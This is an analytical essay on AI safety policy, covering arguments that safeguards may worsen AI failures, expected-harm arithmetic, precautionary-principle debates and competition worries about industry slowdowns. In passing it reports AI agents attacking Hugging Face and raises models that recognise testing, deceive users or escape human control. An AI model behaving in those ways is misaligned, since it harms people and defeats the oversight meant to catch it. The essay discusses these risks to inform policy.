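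Scher and colleagues also point out that governments already use similar powers elsewhere. International inspectors visit more than 700 nuclear facilities, with cameras and other sensors running around the clock. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. But the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. Weapons design is also a much narrower subject than AI research, which has uses in most sciences. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the limits narrow, but they concede that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI.

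## The argument that safety measures make failure worse

Supporters of precaution and of restraint disagree about how much safeguards can achieve. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) accept that AI threatens humanity's existence but argue that some of the measures meant to protect people increase the danger. The argument appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025. They offer it partly as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find the faulty step.

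### The climber and the chalk

A rock climber starts a climb she is certain not to finish. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her get higher, but she will still fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from much higher would kill her, so the bystander should refuse.

Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. AI will eventually fail.
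2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it happens.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Nobody should therefore provide the safety measures.

In this argument, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not count. The second and third premises are about averages. A climber might fall a long way onto pillows or a short way onto spikes, but the argument requires only that higher falls do more harm on average. Others in the AI debate also think failures get worse as systems become more capable. *Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes to three speakers the argument that the damage a failing system can do grows with its capability.

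The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels, and locking a door doesn't create stronger burglars. In the closer case of aircraft, Cappelen and colleagues accept that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger planes and therefore deadlier crashes, but they think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this.

They believe AI is different because safety allows researchers to keep making it more powerful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) explain how this could happen in *AI Survival Stories*. As long as AI systems are safe, researchers will go on making them more powerful, and may accept slightly less control in exchange for much more power. Good safeguards would then lead researchers to build systems that those safeguards can no longer contain.

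### When a safeguard lowers expected harm

Suppose an AI system without a safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of a failure that would kill 10,000 people. Its developer adds a safeguard, feels secure enough to make the system more powerful, and so raises the toll of a failure to 100,000. Whether the safeguard saves lives on average depends on how well it works:

| Safeguard | Chance of failure | Deaths if it fails | Expected deaths |
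|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Fairly good | 8% | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| Just good enough to break even | 5% | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Very good | 3% | 100,000 | 3,000 |

The fairly good safeguard prevents more than four-fifths of failures but still raises the expected number of deaths. Each failure is now ten times as harmful, so the safeguard lowers expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of failure to less than a tenth of what it was.

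In general, let *p*₀ be the chance of failure and *D*₀ the harm it would do without the safeguard, and let *p*₁ and *D*₁ be the same quantities with it. The safeguard lowers expected harm only if:

*p*₁ × *D*₁ < *p*₀ × *D*₀

If a safeguard makes failure *k* times as harmful, it reduces expected harm only if it cuts the chance of failure to less than 1/*k* of its former value. The longer the safeguard delays failure, the larger *k* becomes. If the potential harm doubles every year, a three-year delay makes *k* equal to 8, and a ten-year delay makes it about 1,000.

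If failure is certain, both chances equal 1 and cancel out. The condition is then that *D*₁ must be smaller than *D*₀, and no safeguard that lets the potential harm grow can meet it. Assuming certain failure therefore rules out such safeguards without any assessment of how well they work.

The harm may also have a ceiling. Once a system can kill everyone, extra power can't raise the death toll, so *k* is 1 and any reduction in the chance of failure helps. Cappelen and colleagues reply that there may be no ceiling, since an AI could also enslave and torture people, but they accept that if there is one, the argument applies only below it. If harm is measured in deaths, then, the argument is strongest against safety measures for fairly weak systems and weakest against those for the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

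### Can safety improve faster than danger grows?

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain. The philosophers argue that expecting fewer disasters is not enough, because a disaster that takes longer to arrive will be worse. Optimists have to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows, and the philosophers see three obstacles to this.

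They call one *bottlenecking*. Every safeguard relies at some point on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch. If an operator presses an emergency switch in time on 999 occasions out of 1,000, a plan that relies on that switch will fail on at least one occasion in 1,000, however good the rest of the plan is.

Another is the *perfection barrier*, which they explain with darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Making a powerful system safe requires this kind of precision, but the system can do great damage without any.

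An optimist might hope to use stronger AI to build better safeguards. The philosophers expect *equilibrium fluctuation*, in which danger is sometimes ahead of safety even if both grow equally fast on average. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Luthor needs only a brief lead to cause a disaster, and a later lead would cause a worse one because he would be stronger by then.

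These obstacles make perfect safety unlikely, but a developer can still reduce the chance of failure by combining fallible safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 30 per cent of failures, and they miss them independently, together they miss only 9 per cent. That is low enough to reduce expected harm even if the remaining failures are ten times as harmful. If both miss the same failures, they still miss 30 per cent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that many safety techniques may share weaknesses, so the optimist needs safeguards that fail for different reasons.

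Failure also becomes certain only if the risk stays high enough. A constant 1 per cent annual risk of failure adds up to about 63 per cent over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, there is an 81 per cent chance that failure never happens. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that bottlenecks eventually stop the risk from falling. That is plausible over thousands of years, but it is of little use to a government assessing the next twenty.

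Cappelen and Hawthorne, two of the three philosophers, do not treat human extinction as certain either. They and Goldstein describe four ways humanity might survive: scientists can't build extremely powerful AI, governments ban it, it doesn't have the goal of destroying people, or people can detect and disable systems that do. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent.

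Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have not shown that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with people. He points out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that countries deter one another because they are comparably strong, which might not be true of people and a superintelligence. But they also say they never claimed that alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed. Their position is therefore much weaker than the climber argument's assumption that failure is certain, even though a failure that kills 10,000 people is far more likely than extinction.

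### Can people limit the damage?

Supporters of mitigation accept that AI will fail and try to make the failure less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues object to ordinary measures, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread, only if the measures encourage faster AI development. But they doubt that mitigation could prevent the final catastrophe, because it relies on the same fallible people and equipment as prevention, and because repairing harm is often harder than avoiding it. Deaths cannot be reversed, and even the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond are easy to make but take very precise work to smooth out.

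Cappelen and colleagues add that mitigation could make matters worse by spreading out the possible dates of failure. Suppose a failure would kill 1,000 people in year 1, 25,000 in year 5 and 81,000 in year 9. If mitigation replaced a guaranteed failure in year 5 with one equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9, the average date would stay the same, but expected deaths would rise from 25,000 to 41,000. The arithmetic is correct, but they give no evidence that real mitigation measures spread the dates out like this.

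They concede that handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea." Handles would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. She would climb higher, but her expected injuries might still be less severe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that harm depends on how people deploy a system as well as on what it can do. Limits on who can use a system and what actions it can take, along with measures that contain its failures, may therefore reduce risks without making it less useful. For example, a model that can design a virus is less dangerous if it can't place orders with a laboratory. If such limits mean that a failure does twice as much harm as before, instead of ten times as much, the developer only needs to halve the chance of failure to keep the expected harm the same.

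### Does the first failure matter most?

Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but look at what happens overall. Some hope that people will learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one, as a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. A holist could reply that a terrible fall, unlike a mild one, would end all climbing. Cappelen and colleagues find this reply somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

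Others expect the benefits of a longer-lasting AI system to outweigh the harm of its eventual failure. The philosophers call this speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. That is a fair reply to promises of utopia, but it leaves out the value of the time gained. If safeguards postponed an inevitable catastrophe by 50 years, billions of people would have those years to live, whereas the climber gets little from her extra minutes on the rock.

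The most damaging objection comes from an example in the paper itself. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. A bystander can save only the village, and obviously should. The first attack then hits the town and is 15 times as deadly, but the total death toll falls from 432,000 to 430,000.

Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they question whether AI is like this. They say that a catastrophe that ends humanity is not certain, and that destroying the village might warn the town. If we ignore the city, letting the village burn would lower expected deaths only if it raised the town's chance of survival by more than 2,000/30,000, or about 7 percentage points. They also suggest that safety could make the final catastrophe come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts investment and so advances faster.

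This example shows that the second premise is the weakest. Cappelen and colleagues treat holism as a challenge to the third premise, but a holist can agree that safety measures make AI more powerful when it first fails, and still deny that a worse first failure means a worse world. A worse first fall does mean a worse outcome for the climber, because that fall ends the climb. But an AI company can repair its system after a failure and keep making it more powerful. Withholding safeguards might then add an early disaster without preventing the later one.

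The other premises are easier to repair. Someone who drops the claim that failure is certain can still use the break-even condition to criticise weak safeguards. The third premise is true of safeguards that help a developer continue, though not of a pause. But the second premise is true only if an early failure stops AI development, slows it or teaches people how to avoid something worse.

### Restraint, or small early failures

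A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *AI Safety* objects that the paper overlooks the option of halting AI development, which is the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky propose. A halt would stop AI from growing more powerful, so the argument supports it. In the climbing analogy, this is like the bystander persuading the climber to come down, so that nobody has to decide about the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues do mention banning some AI research, restricting hardware and moving effort away from some kinds of safety work as possible consequences, but they leave the choice open.

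Pacing development could also answer the argument. Amodei wants regulators to block models whose abilities outgrow their safeguards. If each tenfold rise in potential harm required at least a tenfold cut in the chance of failure, expected harm would never increase. But a chance that small is hard to measure, especially in a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

If nobody can halt AI development or pace it effectively, the argument seems to imply that it is better to let AI fail while it is still weak. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the best reason for taking this idea seriously. They imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody sees a need to halt AI development. Years later, a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned such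 systems in time.

One proposal is *accident leveraging*, which means using an accident or near-accident to win a ban on dangerous AI research. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no small engineering change could have prevented it. The historical evidence is mixed. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but cars remain legal even though road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

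Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest using unrest over lost jobs instead, arguing that rapid automation might create enough anger to win a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt it, because the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery and angry workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy. They also expect AI to become harder to remove as the economy comes to depend on it.

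Accident leveraging affects which laws its supporters should prefer. The three philosophers say they may have reason to favour making companies pay for harm afterwards over requiring a licence before release, because licensing prevents more accidents. This goes against both Amodei's plan and the Sanders–Casar bill. They insist that they don't support causing accidents or allowing them in any morally relevant sense, but choosing a system partly because it prevents fewer accidents is uncomfortably close to allowing them.

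Expected-value reasoning strengthens the temptation to let the city burn. Suppose the city has 100,000 people and, without an effective ban, the later failure would certainly kill 8 billion. Letting the city burn would lower expected deaths if it raised the chance of such a ban by more than 1 in 80,000. Nobody can estimate a political effect that precisely. The disaster might just as easily lead governments to take over AI for military use, and an equally small harmful effect would cancel the benefit. The deaths in the city would be certain, and whoever removed the safeguards could not be sure that the failure would stay small.

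Still, the worry that a safeguard can hide a warning is partly right. The answer is to keep the safeguard and publish what it stopped. If the company in the example told everyone that its system had tried to destroy a city, governments would have much of the evidence that the city's destruction would have given them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves think near-accidents may be enough to produce a ban. The attack on Hugging Face, which killed no one, helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing, though it has not led to a halt.

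### Does safety research enable dangerous AI?

A related criticism is that safety research helps companies build and sell systems they would otherwise have to hold back. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, makes this criticism in the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argues that no method of controlling AI is certain to work, and that a superintelligence would exploit the smallest gap. He concludes that safety efforts enable irresponsible development by encouraging people to believe that someone will find the solutions in time. He wants a global pause on frontier development.

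Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that safeguards are either good enough or not. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, agrees that no solution will be perfect but thinks research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt thinks a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion is more likely.

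Even on Yampolskiy's figures, research could raise the total risk of catastrophe by making companies more likely to build a superintelligence. Suppose that they have a 90 per cent chance of building one without the research, and that an uncontrollable superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 90 per cent of 99 per cent, or about 89 per cent. With the research, a superintelligence would be catastrophic 98 per cent of the time, so the total risk would rise if the chance of building one exceeded about 91 per cent. Research that makes a superintelligence only slightly safer can therefore easily do harm if it encourages development. If it instead halved the risk from a superintelligence, it would be worth doing unless it doubled the chance that companies built one.

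The usual reply is that companies will go ahead anyway. Another reader on LessWrong says people are rushing ahead without knowing of any promising alignment method. If that is true, withholding safety research would not slow development, and even a small reduction in risk would be a gain. Safety measures with large drawbacks may also fail because developers refuse to use them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* calls these drawbacks a *safety tax*, and gives the example of building only AI as weak as that of 2010. This would prevent a catastrophe, but the benefits of stronger systems are so great that many developers would ignore the rule. Research that reduces the drawbacks gives developers less reason to skip safety measures.

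Wei Dai, in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes problems that company leaders and officials can easily see from problems they are likely to miss. He argues that leaders probably won't deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving the visible problems brings deployment forward while the hidden ones remain. He concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe.

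Dai's conclusion depends on leaders waiting, and their record is mixed. OpenAI released Astra despite inconclusive safety tests, while Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. If a company would release a model despite a visible problem, solving that problem makes the model safer without speeding up its deployment, as it would if the problem were holding up the release.

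The criticism is strongest for research that mainly makes a product more usable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of two answers and developers adjust the model to give more answers like it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think this may make models easier to use but doubt that it can prevent long-term catastrophe. The criticism is much weaker for research that uncovers hidden problems, since a developer who learns that a model is deceiving its users has a new reason to hold it back.

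## The case against precaution from those who would move faster

Cappelen and his colleagues fear AI and doubt some of the remedies. Other critics object to the remedies because of their downsides, and many want AI development to go faster. They argue that the precautionary principle contradicts itself, that it blocks useful inventions, that its supporters misunderstand what kind of technology AI is, and that a slowdown protects the companies already in the lead. Some people who make one of these arguments reject the others.

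### Sunstein's charge of incoherence

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the logical objection to precaution in the early 2000s, with environmental and medical rules in mind. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he calls the precautionary principle incoherent because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. A review on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek (2018) quotes him as saying the principle "forbids the very steps that it requires." He objects to the strong version of the principle, such as the Wingspread statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk.

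In one of his examples, a government requires years of trials before approving a drug, which protects some patients from harmful drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have helped them. Long and short trials both create risks to health, so a rule against creating such risks would forbid both.

The same thing happens if a hospital considers having an AI model, rather than its radiologists, read lung scans. Suppose that among 10,000 patients the model would find 40 cancers that the radiologists miss, and miss 20 that they find. The strong principle forbids both options, because switching to the model would harm 20 people and keeping the radiologists would harm 40. Anyone who compared the numbers would choose the model, but the principle provides no way to compare them. A regulator who applied it to a frontier model would have to forbid both training the model, since it might help someone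 make a biological weapon, and banning it, since it might have helped someone make a vaccine.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, much as governments spend heavily to prevent terrorist attacks that are individually unlikely. But he thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, so a death AI causes counts for more than a death it would have prevented. They also judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, overlook how improbable a bad outcome is, trust nature too much, and forget the side effects of regulation.

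These habits may explain some of the support for holding AI back, but they can also lead people to worry too little. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people who judge by familiar examples may take the possibility too lightly. Even if a person worries about AI for a bad reason, the danger could still be real.

The paradox also affects only some uses of the principle. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), an article in *Risk Analysis*, distinguishes using the principle as a rule for choosing policies, as a general condition on how officials should choose, and as a guide to what they should believe. Sunstein's objection is strongest against the rule for choosing policies. A law requiring developers to write a safety case before release is closer to a condition on how people choose. It may be expensive, but it doesn't forbid every option.

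### Narrower principles for catastrophes

Sunstein himself proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Laws of Fear*. When the worst case is extremely bad and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, he thinks regulators may take special precautions, but they must still weigh the burdens and new risks those precautions create. Loss of control over a superintelligence fits this description well. The principle supports some precautions against it, but a ban would have to be justified over less burdensome measures.

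The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a stricter rule in his 2006 article *A Core Precautionary Principle*. It is based on *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying maximin to every choice would be absurd, because people would have to stay indoors to avoid traffic. Gardiner therefore limits it to choices that meet three conditions, and considers only realistic outcomes. The table applies his conditions to two possible bans on AI.

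| Gardiner's condition | Ban on superintelligence alone | Ban on every model stronger than today's |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Largely met, since estimates of extinction are opinions | Partly met, since developers can test for some dangers |
| People care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Disputed, because weaker AI might deliver most of the benefits | Hard to meet, because slightly stronger models might find treatments for people who are ill now |
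| The other options have outcomes that people can hardly accept | Met, if extinction is a realistic outcome | Met only if a modest improvement could realistically lead to disaster |

The case for banning only superintelligence is clearly better, but it has a weakness that the table doesn't show. Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, and the worst outcome of a ban might be that a careless rival ignores it and builds superintelligence. If that is realistic, both options have extinction as their worst case and maximin favors neither. A ban that every capable country obeyed would not have this problem.

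Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, addresses Sunstein's paradox in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He starts from much the same idea as the Rio Declaration and adds that the response must be proportionate. By this he means that a version of the principle must not condemn the measure it recommends. If several measures pass this test, he says, people should prefer the least costly.

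Suppose a government acts whenever scientists can describe a plausible route to catastrophe. It considers a long pause because superintelligence might escape control. But the pause could lead to catastrophe by an equally plausible route, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. The government's rule then forbids both pausing and continuing, so it has to require stronger evidence and hold both dangers to the same standard. If only loss of control meets that standard, and capability thresholds would prevent it as well as a pause would, Steel's preference for the less burdensome measure favours the thresholds.

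Precaution about AI can therefore be coherent, provided its supporters count the dangers of restraint as well as those of AI. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify a ban. Supporters of a ban also need to show that the catastrophe is realistic and that milder measures would not prevent it. Amodei and the MIRI researchers disagree on these questions.

### The freedom to innovate

Critics who want more innovation usually accept that rules can weigh risks, but they think regulators systematically undercount the benefits their rules prevent. The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed a *proactionary principle* in reply to the precautionary principle. It treats people's freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. Under this principle, regulators should assess risks scientifically, count the opportunities lost to a restriction, and match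 their measures to the probability and size of the harm. More argues that people did not recognise or understand many of the most important inventions when they first appeared, so a rule that demanded foresight would have blocked them.

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer calls a similar default *permissionless innovation*, in his 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied the argument to AI in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They argued that precaution would limit AI innovation and discourage people from adopting AI, slowing economic growth and social progress.

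AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warns that precaution can stifle innovation, distort priorities and justify protectionism. It describes drug approval as a clear example of precaution, since a company must prove a drug safe before selling it and keep watching for harm afterwards. The paper still accepts some rules for AI, but favours rules for particular applications over general ones. Under application-specific rules, a hospital's diagnostic system might need medical approval, while the general-purpose model behind it would not need separate approval.

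More's principle has the opposite problem from the Wingspread statement. Regulators would have to prove that a system is dangerous, and before anyone builds it, that may be as impossible as proving that it is safe. If the danger is that a superintelligence kills everyone, conclusive evidence would come too late to prevent it.

But More also wants measures to match the probability and size of the harm. With a world population of 8 billion, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Severe restrictions on superintelligence could therefore fit his proactionary principle, if they worked and the estimate was reasonable. People who cite More against all AI regulation have to argue that the risk is far smaller than this, or that the restrictions would fail.

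### Fukushima and asbestos

Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident shows how precaution can go wrong. After the accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors. Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. People then used less of it, including for heating, and more of them died during very cold weather. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated at least 1,280 such deaths from 2011 to 2014. That was slightly more than the number they attributed to the accident itself, most of which resulted from the evacuation.

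Their estimate leaves out any deaths the shutdown avoided by preventing a second accident. But if a second accident would have been about as deadly as the first, it would have had to be practically certain for the shutdown to save lives over those four years. The estimate also covers only large cities and excludes deaths from air pollution. The shutdown is therefore a good example of Sunstein's point, because the government's precaution created a risk that few people were watching.

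Sunstein himself cites a collection of case studies in which governments made the opposite mistake and acted too slowly, on asbestos among other hazards. British factory inspectors warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the material completely until 1999. In 1965, scientists had plausible but unproven evidence that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The collection reports a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos then, instead of in 1993, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in costs.

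Japan's reactor shutdown was an easier mistake to correct than the use of asbestos. Power companies began restarting reactors in 2015, which reduced the harm from then on. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after someone breathes asbestos dust, so by the time the first workers fell ill, thousands of others had already inhaled enough to kill them. Thierer's plan to deal with problems as they arise works for harms that appear quickly and can be repaired, but not for those that are delayed or permanent. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, for example, customers complain and the developer can fix it.

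Most of today's AI products are more like the chatbot than like asbestos, which is a good reason to leave them lightly regulated. Losing control of a superintelligence would be even harder to reverse than asbestos disease, but the evidence for acting early is weaker. Inspectors in 1898 could see sick workers, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence harming anyone. The two cases also don't show which mistake is more common, because people remember them for going badly, and when a precaution works there is often nothing to remember. Those who would move faster also point to people who die waiting for cures. The number of these deaths depends on how long a pause lasts.

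### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view that makes catastrophe seem likely, in which AI is something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They argue that AI is a normal technology now, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and recommend treating it as one.

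The prediction rests on how slowly people adopt technology. Even if a model can do an accountant's work, someone has to turn it into a product, firms have to reorganise, and regulators have to approve its use in sensitive areas. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect years between a new ability and its full economic effect. They admit this delay does not protect anyone from misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. For misuse, they ask whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and how well society can withstand attacks.

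The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but not their view of the risks. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal at all. He argued that new abilities emerge which even developers did not expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they renamed after their essay, replied in May. They think a measure becomes more extraordinary, and needs a better justification, the more it has of these features:

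- It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

Those who would move faster argue that controlling who has advanced AI takes great effort and often fails. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it works partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent barrier, they say, because the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the leaders within months. They call such control brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer *resilience*, which spreads defences across society. Companies that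 make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals could keep backups that a hacker can't reach. These defences would help whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more moderate than many who cite them. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They also consider export controls on chips modest, though not very effective at containing dangerous abilities. They criticize governments for neglecting resilience, and say this happens partly because rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than rules for society at large. They warn that if governments don't invest in resilience, officials may eventually have to take extraordinary measures that cost more and achieve less.

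The two have also questioned some of the evidence for rapid progress. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not publish the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could check whether the agents had copied existing programs. The five still accepted that the project added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

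Kapoor and Narayanan wrote both pieces before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. That attack doesn't fit their account of misuse well, because OpenAI itself was running the agents, not a criminal. A rule restricting OpenAI's training after such an incident would apply to the company directly responsible, respond to harm that had already happened, and be something Congress could pass in the normal way. By their own criteria, it would hardly be extraordinary. A permanent ban on superintelligence is different because it would restrict companies over a harm that nobody has yet seen.

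Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on control of advanced chips, which also counts against the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck. But the bottleneck is temporary. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a developer needs only about 1/240 as many operations after five years. Control over chips could therefore give people several years to build defences. That makes it more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, though it would not last long enough to support a permanent ban.

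*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Its more important criticism is that superintelligent AI would bring changes unlike those of earlier technologies. Resilience lets people recover from each failure and improve their defences, but a superintelligence that defeated them once might not give them another chance. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that they don't expect such a system in the foreseeable future. Their preference for resilience over restraint is therefore only as reliable as that forecast, although the defences they recommend would be worth building either way.

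### Who gains from a slowdown

When the heads of several leading companies supported a slowdown in September 2026, smaller competitors accused them of protecting themselves, NPR reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share".

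Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, said a blanket slowdown arranged privately by companies would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and customers. The AI company Perplexity urged scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, warned that firms shut out of a market may have to sell themselves to the leader or close. NPR also reports that some people fear losing to China and that four customers have filed an antitrust suit.

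These speakers have interests too. Cohere and Perplexity would gain from rules that hold back only their larger rivals, and Bellamy wants his institute to catch up. Bedoya's warning is harder to dismiss because it describes how dominant firms behave in many industries. People who don't favour faster AI can also share the worry. Karpf thinks an unregulated race between a few companies is likely to produce the worst outcome, but objects to letting the company winning it help set the pace.

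The cost of safety rules can also favour large companies. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman said that safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs", but thought pacing was worth them. If meeting a rule costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 40 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Although Meta is a large company, it was trying to catch up with the leaders, so his position is also consistent with the objection.

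Amodei's November essay produced a similar reaction. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote that his proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The South Korean outlet OhmyNews, in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, found the timing suspicious because Google had recently released its Gemini 4 models, which some people judged better than Claude at programming. But Anthropic had also delayed its own next model, which makes little sense as a move against a competitor unless the company expected a law to slow Google too.

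According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Amodei did propose limits on the government's blocking power, but whether they would restrain a determined president depends on the courts and on how precisely Congress defines the risks.

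### Whether rules can spare small developers

Amodei replies that regulation need not concentrate power, because it can be written to hold back the leaders and help their challengers. In a post on X, he says that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic has argued for stricter testing of frontier models than of weaker ones. He wants pacing to slow only the best models while others catch up. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the strongest models need so much computing power. In his view, fair institutions can counteract this, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

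This answers Bellamy's objection if a law follows it. A total freeze would preserve his institute's six-month lag indefinitely. But if regulators slowed only the leading companies, to half their usual speed, his institute would gain half a month on them every month and catch up in a year. The limits would then apply to it too, so it could compete on price or service but not race ahead. The Sanders–Casar moratorium is closer to the freeze Bellamy fears, because it would stop companies from training any new model above its threshold while the leaders kept selling the strong models they had already released.

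Anthropic's own lobbying has made Amodei's assurance less convincing. In October, an AI safety bill that the company had drafted leaked from Congress, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but objected that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces his post.

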